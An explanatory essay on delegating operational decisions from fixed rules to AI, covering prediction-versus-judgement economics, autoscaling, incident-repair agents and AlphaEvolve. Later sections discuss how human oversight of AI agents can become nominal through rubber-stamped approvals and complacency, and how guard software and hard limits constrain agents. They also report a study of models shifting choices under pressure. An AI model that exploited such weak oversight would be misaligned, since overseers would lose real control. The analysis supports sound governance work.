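# Delegating judgement to AI in formerly rule-based business and operational processes

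## Fixed rules, AI decisions and the economics of choosing between them

Businesses run much of their daily work by fixed rules. A web company's software adds a server when the load on the existing ones passes 70 per cent. A shop's system orders another case of soap when fewer than twenty bars remain. An accounts department pays every invoice that agrees with its purchase order. Firms are now replacing some of these rules with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which assess each case and choose a response. A firm must decide whether getting responses better suited to each case is worth the extra cost and the new kinds of mistake.

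A rule is an instruction fixed in advance that gives the same response whenever its condition holds, whatever else is true. For example, if software finds that fewer than twenty bars are in stock, it orders a case. Cases that the rules do not cover, such as an invoice that differs from its purchase order by £40, go into an exception queue, where a person deals with them one at a time. Only the people who write the rules and those who work through the queue can use discretion.

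A fixed rule costs almost nothing to apply once it is written, and its results are predictable. An auditor can check whether the rule's condition was met and whether the required response followed. Other departments can also plan around the rule, and over the years they do. In *AI could fundamentally change the way systems are built...if we let it*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans give the example of network television, which set aside eight minutes of every half-hour for advertising, so writers wrote twenty-two-minute episodes with natural pauses for the breaks. They say such rules become the glue of a system. A firm that changes one may have to change everything that people have fitted to it.

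The drawback is that a rule responds only to its condition. The shop's system will reorder a soap even on the day the manufacturer announces a better one.

### Rules, predictions and whole choices

In UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives the example of people without a weather forecast, who either always carry an umbrella or never do. They follow a rule they settled on once and no longer think about. A forecast lets them choose each morning instead.

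An AI decision is a choice that an AI system makes for a particular case, using more information than a rule would. In a common hybrid of the two, a statistical model makes a prediction and a fixed rule sets the response. For example, a bank that handles card payments could use a plain rule and refuse every foreign payment above $2,000. With a hybrid, it could have a model estimate the probability that each payment is fraudulent, and refuse the payment if the estimate is above 5 per cent. The estimate depends on the case, but the response to any given estimate is fixed. With an AI decision, the bank could give an AI system the payment details, the customer's history and any recent messages, and let the system decide whether to approve the payment, refuse it or contact the customer.

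In the hybrid, somebody has to choose the 5 per cent threshold. Suppose refusing an honest customer costs the bank $5 in fees and goodwill, and approving a fraud costs it $95. At a fraud probability of 5 per cent, the expected loss is $4.75 whether the bank approves (0.05 × $95) or refuses (0.95 × $5). Above that probability, refusing is cheaper. If the bank decides that refusing an honest customer costs it $20, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent, even though the prediction is the same.

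Judgement is deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be, which is separate from predicting which one will occur. The distinction comes from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), who also use card fraud to explain it in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They treat judgement as work that takes time and effort, and assume that only people can do it.

Some vendors now build products for the hybrid arrangement. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, discusses a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns a decision and a probability in a form that other software can read. The software can then act when the probability is above a set threshold and pass the case to a person when it is below. Hill warns that such thresholds change decision rights in practice. An engineer who lowers the cut-off for automatic action from 95 to 80 per cent is also deciding how many cases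 a person will see, though the engineer may think of the change as tuning.

### When a decision beats a rule

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) present a small model of the choice between rules and decisions in *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*. The paper was later published in a journal as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024). The world is in one of two states, and the firm has two actions, each suited to a different state. An action that matches the state pays R, and one that doesn't pays a smaller amount, r. The more common state has probability p, which is above one half. A prediction of the state is right with probability e. Deciding case by case costs λ each time because a person or machine has to process the information.

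A firm that follows a rule always takes the action that suits the common state. It is right with probability p, so on average it earns

pR + (1 − p)r.

A firm that follows the prediction is right with probability e and pays the cost of deciding:

eR + (1 − e)r − λ.

Subtract the first expression from the second, and the decision is at least as good as the rule when

(e − p)(R − r) ≥ λ.

The first bracket is how much more often the prediction is right than the rule is, and the second is the value of being right.

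Suppose a company's rule is to set up its servers for ordinary demand, which occurs in 80 per cent of hours. An hour is worth 100 if the set-up matches demand and 60 if it doesn't. A forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time is right 10 percentage points more often than the rule. It gains 0.1 × 40 = 4 an hour, so the company should use it if deciding costs less than 4 an hour. A forecast that is right 75 per cent of the time is much better than a coin toss but is right less often than the rule, so using it would lose the company 2 an hour even if the forecast were free.

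The rule in this model is cruder than most real ones because it always prescribes the same action, whereas a threshold on server load responds to load. The comparison still holds if p is taken as the share of cases the existing rule gets right, and the higher p is, the less there is to gain from replacing the rule.

Cheaper AI lowers λ. Hill suggests that a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might start checking all of them. But λ includes more than the price of running a model. It also includes the costs of assembling evidence, specifying criteria, handling exceptions and correcting errors, which may not fall at the same rate. No fall in λ justifies replacing a rule with a prediction that is right less often.

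The sum also covers a single task in isolation, so it leaves out the problems that a unit's more variable choices cause for the units that depend on it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) study these problems in *Artificial intelligence adoption and system‐wide change*.

### Protection, slack and hidden uncertainty

Firms that follow fixed rules prepare for the cases those rules get wrong. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preparation. Protection makes such cases rarer, as fireproof materials make fires rarer. Slack, which they call insurance, is spare stock, capacity or time that a firm holds to make a wrong choice less harmful. Similarly, a fire brigade on call limits the damage from a fire but does not prevent it.

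Both reduce what a prediction can add. If protection raises the probability of the common state by x, and slack raises the payoff from a mismatch by Δ, the condition for adopting the prediction becomes

(e − p − x)(R − r − Δ) ≥ λ.

The company with the servers might smooth its customers' demand so that ordinary hours make up 84 per cent of the total, and keep standby machines that raise the mismatch payoff from 60 to 80. The same 90 per cent forecast would then gain 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 an hour instead of 4. If deciding costs 2, the forecast was worth using before these measures but no longer is.

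A newcomer might choose differently. Suppose the two measures together cost 3.5 an hour. A newcomer that buys both and follows the rule earns 96.8 on average, or 93.3 after paying for them. It does better if it buys neither and follows the forecast, which earns 96, or 94 after the cost of deciding. The established company has already paid for its measures and cannot get the money back, so it earns 96.8 if it keeps the rule and 96 if it adds the forecast. Two well-run firms with the same technology can therefore rationally make opposite choices, and the older firm is not necessarily keeping its rule out of inertia.

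Agrawal and colleagues find that a firm that starts from nothing has no use for protection once it follows predictions, because in their model it does equally well in either state as long as it knows which one is coming. The value of slack depends on how often the firm chooses wrongly, so accurate predictions reduce the need for it. If predictions are good enough to use but wrong more often than the old, well-protected rule, the firm needs more slack than before, so selling off spare stock while introducing such an AI system would be a mistake.

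Protection and slack can also work so well that people forget what they were for, an effect the formula does not capture. Large airports contain shops and restaurants because travellers, unsure how long the journey and the security queue will take, arrive early and wait. The more pleasant the wait, the less people think of travel time as something to predict. Private terminals are bare because their passengers hardly wait. In another example, based on the story of the three little pigs, a town that once feared wolves requires brick in its building code and keeps building in brick after the wolves have gone. In the UX Magazine interview, Gans adds the example of a hospital patient who stays an extra night for observation, occupying a bed while the doctors wait for information.

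A company with too many servers is in a similar position. It has no outages, so its managers see no forecasting problem, and the cost of poor forecasting appears in the accounts as ordinary hardware spending. When no disaster happens, managers cannot tell whether their precautions prevented one or the danger had passed, so they do not know whether the protection is still worth having. Slack can also decay without anyone noticing. Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris had no sprinklers in its roof and relied on a quick response to any fire. When fire broke out in 2019, half an hour passed between the alert and the discovery of the flames, and the pipe meant to carry water into the building had a leak that nobody had found.

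These are illustrations, and the authors offer no measurements. They suggest that future work compare how spending on protection and slack changes at firms that adopt AI and at similar firms that do not. Until someone makes that comparison, the argument is a reason to look for hidden uncertainty but does not show how much there is.

### When one mistake costs far more than the other

So far both mistakes have cost the same. In most operational work they do not. Consider a company that must decide, for each server, whether to keep it running or shut it down. Half the time the server turns out to be needed and half the time it is idle, so p = 1/2. To keep the sum simple, let deciding cost nothing, so λ = 0. The payoffs are these:

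| | Server needed | Server idle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it running | 100 | 60 |
| Shut it down | −400 | 100 |

Keeping an idle server wastes some electricity and rent. Shutting down a needed one cuts off customers.

A rule of always keeping the server earns 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80. If the company instead follows a prediction that is 90 per cent accurate in both states, it earns 100 nine times out of ten. The two possible mistakes are equally likely, so a mistake earns (60 − 400)/2 = −170 on average. The overall average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−170) = 73, which is less than the rule earns, even though the rule is wrong half the time and the prediction only one time in ten.

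The break-even accuracy solves 100e − 170(1 − e) = 80, which gives e = 250/270, or about 92.6 per cent. If a bad shutdown paid 60, like the other mistake, the same 90 per cent prediction would earn 96 instead of 73 and beat the rule's 80.

Agrawal and colleagues prove the general result that the return to adopting AI falls as the more serious mistake gets worse. They draw on economist Timothy Bresnahan's contrast between Amazon and Facebook. A poor product recommendation loses Amazon a sale, but offensive material that gets past Facebook's filter may drive away users, so Facebook employs thousands of people to moderate content alongside its AI.

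The figure of 73 applies only if the company follows every prediction. It would do better to ignore an "idle" prediction that is 90 per cent reliable, because shutting the server down earns 50 on average and keeping it running earns 64. In real systems, however, some predictions are more reliable than others. Suppose that half are 98 per cent reliable and half are 82 per cent reliable, which still averages 90, and that a confidence score distinguishes them. If the company shuts a server down only when an "idle" prediction is in the more reliable half, its average rises to 87.3, which is better than using the rule or following every prediction. A company can therefore decide little from an overall accuracy figure until it knows which cases the errors fall in and whether the system can flag them.

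Slack can also favour AI. If a standby machine could take over within seconds, a bad shutdown might cost 100 instead of 400. Following every prediction would then earn 88, before the cost of the standby. A company using the old rule would not have bought that machine, because it never shut servers down and so had no mistaken shutdowns to protect against. Slack makes AI less attractive when it reduces the harm from the rule's mistakes, as in the earlier formula, but it can make adoption worthwhile when it reduces the harm from the AI system's own mistakes.

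### Who supplies the judgement

These calculations all assume that the payoffs are known. Somebody at the company has set the loss from a bad shutdown at 400, and the AI system only predicts whether the server will be idle. That division of labour suited the machine learning of the 2010s, but it works less well for agents, which are AI systems, usually built on language models, that take actions through software tools as well as giving advice. An agent told to cut the hosting bill without upsetting customers has to weigh the savings against the risk to customers in every case, and nobody may ever have put a number on the loss from a bad shutdown.

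Avi Goldfarb, one of the model's three authors, accepts part of this. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, he agrees that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict judgement. The obstacles are that there may never be enough data, that what people want changes over time, and that nobody observes how the rejected option would have turned out. Goldfarb thinks people must still decide what to do about a prediction that may be wrong, such as whether to pay for a better one or to run the garden sprinkler anyway in case the forecast of rain is mistaken. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, objected that a reasoning model can look up a second forecast, read the news and decide how much checking the question deserves. Fradkin describes more accurately what agents can do, but an agent that can weigh outcomes may not weigh them as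 the firm would.

In the server example, an agent whose predictions are sound can still earn the company less than it could have had, because the agent weighs losses differently. Suppose its training leads it to treat a bad shutdown as a loss of 100, when the company's true loss is 400. The agent will then shut the server down whenever the server is more than about 83 per cent likely to be idle. If the likelihood is 90 per cent, the company averages 50 from the shutdown, when it could have had 64.

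Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, looks for such differences directly in *Behavioural feasible set*. Park argues that a prediction is an input to a decision, whereas a language model's recommendation is a proposed action with reasons, so a firm that relies on it is delegating judgement. The firm is also delegating to the vendor, whose training of the model shaped the priorities behind the recommendation.

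Park gave four models twenty business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the plant can either keep producing and monitor the problem or stop to find the source. When the wording was neutral, two small commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the more cautious or principled option in all fifty runs of every dilemma. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or a competitor. The majority answer changed in 15 of the 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure for the GPT model and in 1 of 60 for Claude. A comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant suggests that this training makes answers less likely to change under pressure. The raw version switched in 20 of the 30 combinations where it had started out cautious,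 and the trained version in 5 of 57. Training also changed how the model ranked the parties affected by a decision. The raw version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of runs and customers first in 8 per cent, while the trained version put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent.

Many firms would want a system that refuses to relax food safety when money is short, so the rigidity is not in itself a fault. Park also concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but this goes beyond the evidence, since the tests used deliberately simple prompts without the detailed written policy that a careful firm would supply. The models tested were also small, and newer systems have overtaken them. The tests do show that a vendor's training can give a model a definite ordering of interests, and that a firm that never tests for it will not know what ordering it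 has bought. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb advises organisations to work out what matters to them before talking to any vendor, because afterwards the vendor's idea of a good outcome will sound convincing.

A firm may knowingly accept worse decisions when it hands over judgement. In a related model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

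### Formal and real authority

Most firms that delegate in this way keep a person nominally in charge. How useful that is depends on whether the person has real authority as well as formal authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the official right to decide and real authority as effective control over what the organisation decides.

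In their model, a subordinate studies some possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who can overrule the recommendation. The superior can also study the projects and pick the one that best suits the firm, but this takes effort. Without studying them, the superior does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could easily be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Overload and urgency make this more likely. For example, a stock manager may have to sign off on each order before the ordering system places it. If the system sends 400 orders a day, spending one minute on each would take the manager nearly seven hours. The manager will study a few and simply approve the rest, so the system in effect decides those orders.

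Aghion and Tirole modelled human subordinates, who have careers and preferences and who work harder when nobody can overrule them. AI systems do not need that incentive. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to AI and finds that a better AI system gives the person working with it less reason to study the options. The person may "fall asleep at the wheel", and the resulting loss can outweigh the gain from the AI system. In the paper's worked case, the person wants exactly what the firm wants and the AI system has the final say. A system that finds the best option half the time then halves the person's effort and leaves the firm with three-quarters of what it would have earned with no AI. That figure depends on a convenient assumption about the cost of effort and should not be expected in a real business, but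 the direction of the effect means that a firm cannot add a fairly good AI system to a fairly good employee and count on getting the best of both.

It helps, then, to ask separately who decides, who can stop the decision and who answers for it.

Delegation to AI can be a matter of degree. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a weighted average of the AI system's recommendation and that of a tested fallback. If the AI system proposes 40 servers, the old rule proposes 60 and the firm gives the AI system a weight of one quarter, the firm runs 55. Averaging works for quantities but not for a choice between keeping a server and shutting it down. For agents in supply chains, *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) separates authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them. An agent that may place any order, but only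 after sign-off, formally has wide authority and little autonomy. Formal permissions may not match practice, however. In an invented example from *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a company's software records who may approve customer discounts, but staff actually rely on a colleague whom the software does not list. An agent that takes its permissions from the software will miss the person who really decides.

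A person can stop a decision before the system acts, by refusing to sign it off, or step in afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call the second arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without approval, and because stepping in later is costly, the superior does so only when the damage is large and lets smaller mistakes stand. To override a system, meaning to change an action it has chosen or recommended, reviewers need adequate information, competence and time, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. They also need to be able to refuse or stop the action in practice. A firm can also set a hard limit, a fixed bound that software outside the AI system enforces, such as a ban on shutting down more than five servers an hour. A hard limit is itself a rule, so it works at any hour without anyone's attention.

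Park observes that when a vendor narrows the options in advance, managers remain responsible for decisions they only partly control. Aghion and Tirole had already noted a growing view among legal specialists that liability should take account of real authority as well as formal authority. On that view, a director who oversees only a few activities should bear more of the liability for them, because the director has had time to examine them.

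## Cloud computing capacity: from thresholds to learned scaling

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider can change how many it uses from one minute to the next, and an autoscaler is software that makes these changes automatically. If it provides too little capacity, customers wait or see error messages, and if it provides too much, the company pays for idle machines. The results show up within minutes, so it is easier here than in most businesses to measure whether a learned system does better than a rule.

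### The threshold rule

Kubernetes is open-source software for running applications across a group of machines. It runs each part of an application as a number of identical copies, or replicas, and its standard autoscaler adjusts that number to keep a chosen measurement near a target. The usual measurement is processor load, as a percentage of what each replica has requested. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler checks the average every 15 seconds and calculates

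desired replicas = ceiling(current replicas × current metric ÷ target metric),

where "ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose ten replicas are running at an average load of 90 per cent and the target is 60 per cent. The formula gives 10 × 90 ÷ 60 = 15, so the autoscaler starts five more. If the total work stays the same, spreading it over fifteen replicas brings the average down to 60 per cent.

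The threshold rule responds only after load has arrived. New replicas take time to start, and the old ones stay overloaded until they do. *VERA* (2026), which proposes a learned autoscaler for memory, adds that people have to tune the thresholds by hand for each application.

The rule can also oscillate. If demand dips for a minute and the load on the fifteen replicas falls to 40 per cent, the formula cuts them to ten. When demand recovers, the load on those ten is 90 per cent again, and the autoscaler has to restart the five it has just removed. Engineers call this flapping. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) points out that its severity depends on details such as how often the software takes measurements and how long the control loop takes to act.

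A third weakness is that the autoscaler relies on one number to measure load. An application may be slow because it is waiting for a database, but its processors are nearly idle, so the autoscaler does nothing. Averages can also hide an overloaded program if quieter programs in the same replica keep the total within the target.

Kubernetes has accumulated workarounds for these problems. By default, the autoscaler ignores deviations of up to 10 per cent from its target, so with a target of 60 it does nothing between 54 and 66. Before removing replicas, it checks the replica counts it recommended over the last five minutes and uses the highest. A team can set a minimum and maximum number of replicas, or have the autoscaler track several measurements and use the highest replica count calculated from any of them.

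Most of these patches favour keeping capacity. The autoscaler waits five minutes before removing replicas but adds them without waiting. That makes sense if, as in the earlier server example, cutting off customers costs far more than running an idle machine. Setting the target involves the same judgement, since a target of 50 per cent leaves more spare capacity than one of 80. An engineer made these choices in advance, and the rule applies them at every hour of the year.

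### How Google's Autopilot chose its limits

Google had replaced much of this hand-tuning by 2020. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the autoscaler for Google's internal cloud, which by then managed jobs accounting for more than 48 per cent of the company's computing use. A job is a service or a piece of processing, made up of one or more tasks that each run on one machine. Engineers had to declare how much memory each task could use, and a task that went over its limit could be killed, known as an out-of-memory failure. Since nobody knew exactly how much a task would need, engineers asked for too much memory.

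Autopilot can change the number of tasks, as Kubernetes does, but the paper is mostly about how it sets each task's memory limit. Autopilot starts from a record of the task's peak memory use in every five-minute period. The simpler of its two methods is still a rule. It gives recent peaks more weight, with a peak's weight halving every 48 hours. For most large jobs, it then takes the 98th percentile of the weighted peaks and adds a safety margin of 10 to 15 per cent.

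The second method uses machine learning. For each possible limit, it counts the past measurements that fall above the limit, which represent failures and delays, and those that fall below it, which represent wasted hardware. It then multiplies each count by a weight, adds a penalty for changing the limit, and chooses the limit with the lowest total.

Suppose that of 100 past measurements, 60 were at 4 gigabytes, 38 at 5 and 2 at 8. Ignore the penalty for changes, and let each measurement below the limit cost 1:

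| Limit | Measurements above | Measurements below | Total if each one above costs 3 | Total if each one above costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 40 | 0 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 5 GB | 2 | 60 | 66 | 120 |
| 8 GB | 0 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

For the same history, the best limit is 5 gigabytes with the lower weight and 8 gigabytes with the higher one. Google's engineers used their judgement to choose the weights, which Autopilot then applied to each job. To choose them, they simulated Autopilot on records from real jobs and examined by hand the jobs for which it did unusually badly.

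Autopilot runs many versions of this calculation, which differ in how fast they discount the past and how large a safety margin they add. It learns which version to use for each job by choosing the one that would have performed best on that job's history, with a penalty for switching versions. A job with rapidly changing needs may get a version that adjusts its limit slowly, while a steadier job gets a different one.

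Autopilot can compare the versions because it can calculate afterwards how well almost any limit would have worked. Goldfarb's objection to machines learning judgement, that nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out, therefore mostly doesn't apply here. The exception is a task that was killed, because nobody can observe how much more memory it would have used.

Rzadca and colleagues compared samples of 5,000 jobs under each method over a month. Some of the manual limits were "hard", so a task was terminated as soon as it exceeded its limit. Others were "soft", which let a task exceed its limit while its machine had spare memory. A job-day is one job on one day, and it counts as serious if the job lost at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was more.

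| How the limit was set | Average share of reserved memory unused | Out-of-memory failures per task per day | Serious job-days in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, simpler method | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

The machine learning method left the least memory unused and had the fewest days with serious problems, but it caused more individual failures than the simpler method. Google designed it this way because most of its services can lose a task without customers noticing, so it accepts occasional failures in order to use fewer machines. A firm whose services could not tolerate such failures would have reason to prefer the simpler method.

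Google did not assign jobs to the methods at random, and the jobs that remained under manual control may have been the difficult ones. A better comparison uses 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. The average share of memory they left unused fell from 75 per cent in the month before to 20 per cent in the month after, and the number of job-days with any out-of-memory failure fell from 348 to 48. The total memory they wasted fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to the equivalent of 162. The sample included only jobs that had moved successfully, though Rzadca and colleagues say that most did.

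The manual limits were also a weak baseline. Across 10,000 jobs, engineers changed a limit only 334 times in a month, while Autopilot made changes a few hundred times as often. Autopilot's simpler method, which applies fixed formulas, achieved much of the improvement, so a good part of the gain may have come from revising the limits often, which a rule can also do.

### Forecasts against thresholds

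Autopilot learns from past use. Predictive scaling also forecasts demand, so that new capacity is ready before customers arrive. Salesforce, the business software company, says it uses AI to do this but gives no measurements of the effect. *ScaleBench* (Wang, Alam and Ullah, 2026) reports that the built-in threshold autoscaler remains the most widely adopted in Kubernetes.

The value of forecasting depends heavily on how long a new replica takes to start. An ordinary web application can start one in seconds, but a large language model may take two to ten minutes because the machine must first load between 14 and 140 gigabytes of data. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) tested a forecasting autoscaler on a real cluster under these conditions, with a target for how soon the model begins its answer. Violations of the target fell from 63.5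 per cent with a reactive autoscaler to 3.7 per cent with forecasting.

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with an ordinary web application. They ran a sample online shop with ten components on two small virtual machines, and varied the number of simulated customers according to a record of Wikipedia traffic. They counted a request as a violation if it took more than half a second. Under the threshold rule, 1.00 per cent of requests were violations with a target of 50 per cent, and 4.71 per cent were with a target of 80 per cent. Under PBScaler, a research system that uses machine learning, 29.50 per cent of requests were violations.

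PBScaler tries to find the component that is slowing the others, then searches for the fewest replicas that a trained model predicts will remove the delay. In the test it ran many replicas and still had frequent delays, which suggests that it was adding them in the wrong places. It also starts work only after requests have become too slow, so it reacts as late as the rule it is meant to improve on. The winning rule's drawback was that it added replicas more aggressively than the rule with the 80 per cent target.

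This test covered one application and ran each autoscaler for 36 minutes. Other tests have favoured learning. In *Collective Autoscaling for Cloud Microservices* (2021), a learned system called COLA met its target for response times on 53 of 63 workloads, and on those it cost 19.3 per cent less on average than the next cheapest autoscaler. These results fit the earlier condition that a prediction must be right often enough to cover its cost before it replaces a rule. A forecast can improve little on a prompt rule when replicas start in seconds, but it has more to offer when they take ten minutes, because the rule then leaves the application short of capacity for that long after every surge. The ScaleBench results also suggest that a firm should try a different threshold before it buys anything, because lowering the target from 80 to 50 per cent removed nearly four-fifths of the violations.

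None of these systems is an agent. *ORACL* (2026) proposes using a language model to reason step by step about how to scale an application. ScaleBench did not test such a system, so its results cannot show whether an agent would beat the threshold rule on delay or cost. Large firms have published more about agents that find and repair faults than about agents that scale applications.

### Agents that repair systems

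Cloud companies have long automated repairs with runbooks, which are written procedures for known faults. For example, an engineer might follow a runbook to restart a service that has stopped responding. When a fault has no runbook, an AI agent can read the logs, check what has changed recently and form a hypothesis about the cause.

Some of Meta's AI agents find and fix inefficient software. Meta (2026) says that they have recovered hundreds of megawatts of power and shortened investigations from hours to minutes. Other agents help engineers during incidents. *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026), by a Meta engineer, reports that the median time from detecting a fault to containing it fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8 over a year. The agent's first hypothesis about the cause was correct only about 40 per cent of the time.

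These figures are consistent because a person checks the agent's hypothesis. In one of Mitra's examples, errors rose on a recommendation service in the middle of the night. The agent checked recent software releases, settings and machine health at the same time. It found that somebody had changed a setting shortly before the errors began, and proposed changing it back. The on-call engineer reviewed the evidence and approved. When a hypothesis is wrong, the engineer loses some time but keeps the evidence the agent has gathered. An agent acting alone on its first hypothesis would address the wrong cause in six incidents out of ten.

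Mitra also reports that the agent's leading hypothesis matched a senior engineer's about 80 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same incidents, the senior engineers were right first time in at most 60 per cent of them: the 40 per cent where the agent was right, plus up to 20 per cent where they disagreed with it. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor measure of whether a diagnosis is correct. An earlier Meta tool for faults in its web code identified the cause in 42 per cent of past cases, according to Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024). The two tools faced different incidents, so their similar scores do not show a lack of technical progress.

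The 60 per cent saving comes from comparing two periods, and other things at Meta may have changed between them. Google ran a controlled comparison of a similar tool. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running) that giving on-call engineers an AI-written hypothesis reduced the average time to contain an incident by 10 per cent. A dashboard that gathers evidence for each incident brought a reduction of about 44 per cent, but only for the incidents it supports. The tools and incidents differ from Meta's, but 10 per cent is the safer estimate of the effect of a hypothesis alone.

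Google lets an agent called AI Operator carry out some repairs. When an alert arrives, the agent runs several investigations at once, decides on a cause and chooses a remedy. An engineer must approve the remedy for critical operations, but the agent may handle minor incidents without approval. After applying the remedy, it waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. If it cannot find the cause, it hands the incident and its notes to an engineer.

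AI Operator cannot change Google's systems directly. It sends each request to separate software, which runs a trial of the action and checks that it concerns an open incident. If the agent requests to stop sending traffic to one group of machines, the software checks that the other groups have room for the traffic and limits how many such actions can happen at once. If the risk looks high, the software withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer for approval. In moving from fixed repair procedures to an agent, Google has written new fixed rules to limit what the agent can do.

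Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and they show one in which it misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the fault. They do not report how often the agent acts wrongly, so an outsider cannot tell whether its repairs are safer than an engineer's or how much damage the limits have prevented.

Smaller firms can buy similar agents. The vendor NeuBird launched one in December 2026 that takes charge of an incident and calls in people when it needs their judgement. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), NeuBird's president says the agent can cut the time to release a security patch from a week to seconds, subject to the customer's approvals. Those seconds would include the approvals only if the customer had granted them in advance.

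### Having AI write the rule

A firm can also use AI to write a better rule and then use that rule to make the decisions. Google did this for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the new rule addresses the problem of stranded resources. For example, if a machine's memory is full while half its processors are free, no further job will fit and those processors sit idle.

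In AlphaEvolve, language models propose computer programs, and an automated evaluator tests and scores them. The system stores the programs with their scores and uses them to prompt the next round. After many rounds, it produced a short scheduling rule for Borg. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

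Google preferred readable code for operational reasons. Engineers can see why the rule placed a job where it did, predict what the rule will do, correct it and install it easily. A language model that chose a machine for each job would be harder to understand, predict, correct and install, and Google would have to pay for its reasoning every time. With AlphaEvolve, Google pays for the search once, and the finished rule costs almost nothing to apply. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. According to *AlphaEvolve on Cloud* (Beyer, 2026), a customer supplies an existing algorithm and a goal, and gets back improved, readable code.

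The legal scholar Frank Fagan gives a general reason to expect more of this in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). He argues that owners give managers discretion because a fixed instruction cannot cover everything that might happen. A manager told to buy materials at a set price, for example, would miss a fall in the market. If a machine can calculate the best response to each contingency, owners have less need to grant discretion and can have the machine apply detailed rules instead.

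Borg's scheduling fits this argument well because Google repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, has records of past jobs, and can score a proposed rule before using it. Autopilot is another example, and it suggests that a rule with the right information may need no learning. For Google's file servers, the total size of the stored files predicts the load better than past use does, so Google let its engineers supply their own formulas for such cases. Within three months these custom methods were managing 13 per cent of the company's computing resources.

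Incident repair fits less well. Birol Yildiz, who runs the incident-response company iLert, says in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* that the firm first gave its agent more than a thousand lines of instructions on how to investigate. It has since moved towards telling the agent what to achieve and letting it choose the method. Yildiz says models have improved so quickly that detailed guidance soon gets in their way. However, iLert has limited evidence that the looser approach gives better diagnoses, because customers seldom report whether a diagnosis was right.

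More computing power makes it easier both to find a good rule and to judge each case, so it does not settle which a firm should use. The choice depends more on whether the firm can test a rule before relying on it and whether it can wait for an answer. A rule suits job scheduling because Google can score one automatically and a scheduler cannot pause for minutes over every job. Judgement suits an unfamiliar outage because nobody has prepared a test for it, and the four minutes that iLert allows its agent are short compared with the hours an outage may last. Fagan accepts that discretion will survive where nobody can foresee the changes a firm will face.

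The boundary between rules and judgement also moves. After an incident at Meta, engineers add what they learned to the agent's written procedure, such as an instruction to check settings before software releases. The agent works out an unfamiliar fault the first time, and when the same fault recurs it follows something closer to a rule.

### Bounds, bills and on-call engineers

In most of these systems, the people who run a service set the bounds on its autoscaler. A team using Kubernetes chooses the minimum and maximum number of replicas. Users of Google's Autopilot could set upper and lower bounds on memory, and at first each team decided whether to use Autopilot. Before a team switched, its dashboard showed the limits Autopilot would have chosen, so the engineers could see without risk how it would have handled a few busy days. Google later made Autopilot the default for small and new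 jobs but let users opt out, and met almost no resistance.

Bounds on the number of replicas can cause failures. If a shop sets a maximum of 50 replicas and a sale brings in enough customers to need 70, the autoscaler stops at 50 and customers wait. Without a maximum, a fault that drives up the load could run up an enormous bill. The team has to decide which risk is worse when it sets the maximum, and revise the maximum as the business grows.

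Whoever reserves spare capacity usually pays for it. Google charges its internal teams for the resources they reserve, used or not, and gives each team a quota. Rzadca and colleagues found that these measures had only a limited effect, because a team that reserved too little suffered far more than it saved. Public cloud providers charge for reserved machines in a similar way. A provider that also supplies the autoscaler earns more when the autoscaler reserves too much, so customers have reason to check its target and maximum themselves.

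When the system is wrong, the service's own on-call engineer gets the alert. Engineers may get fewer alerts than before. One Google service went from three a week to less than one after moving to Autopilot, and the remaining alerts had other causes. But the engineer now has to work out whether the service or the autoscaler is at fault. One team blamed Autopilot's limits when its tasks kept running out of memory, and took weeks to find that its own program was writing to the wrong part of memory.

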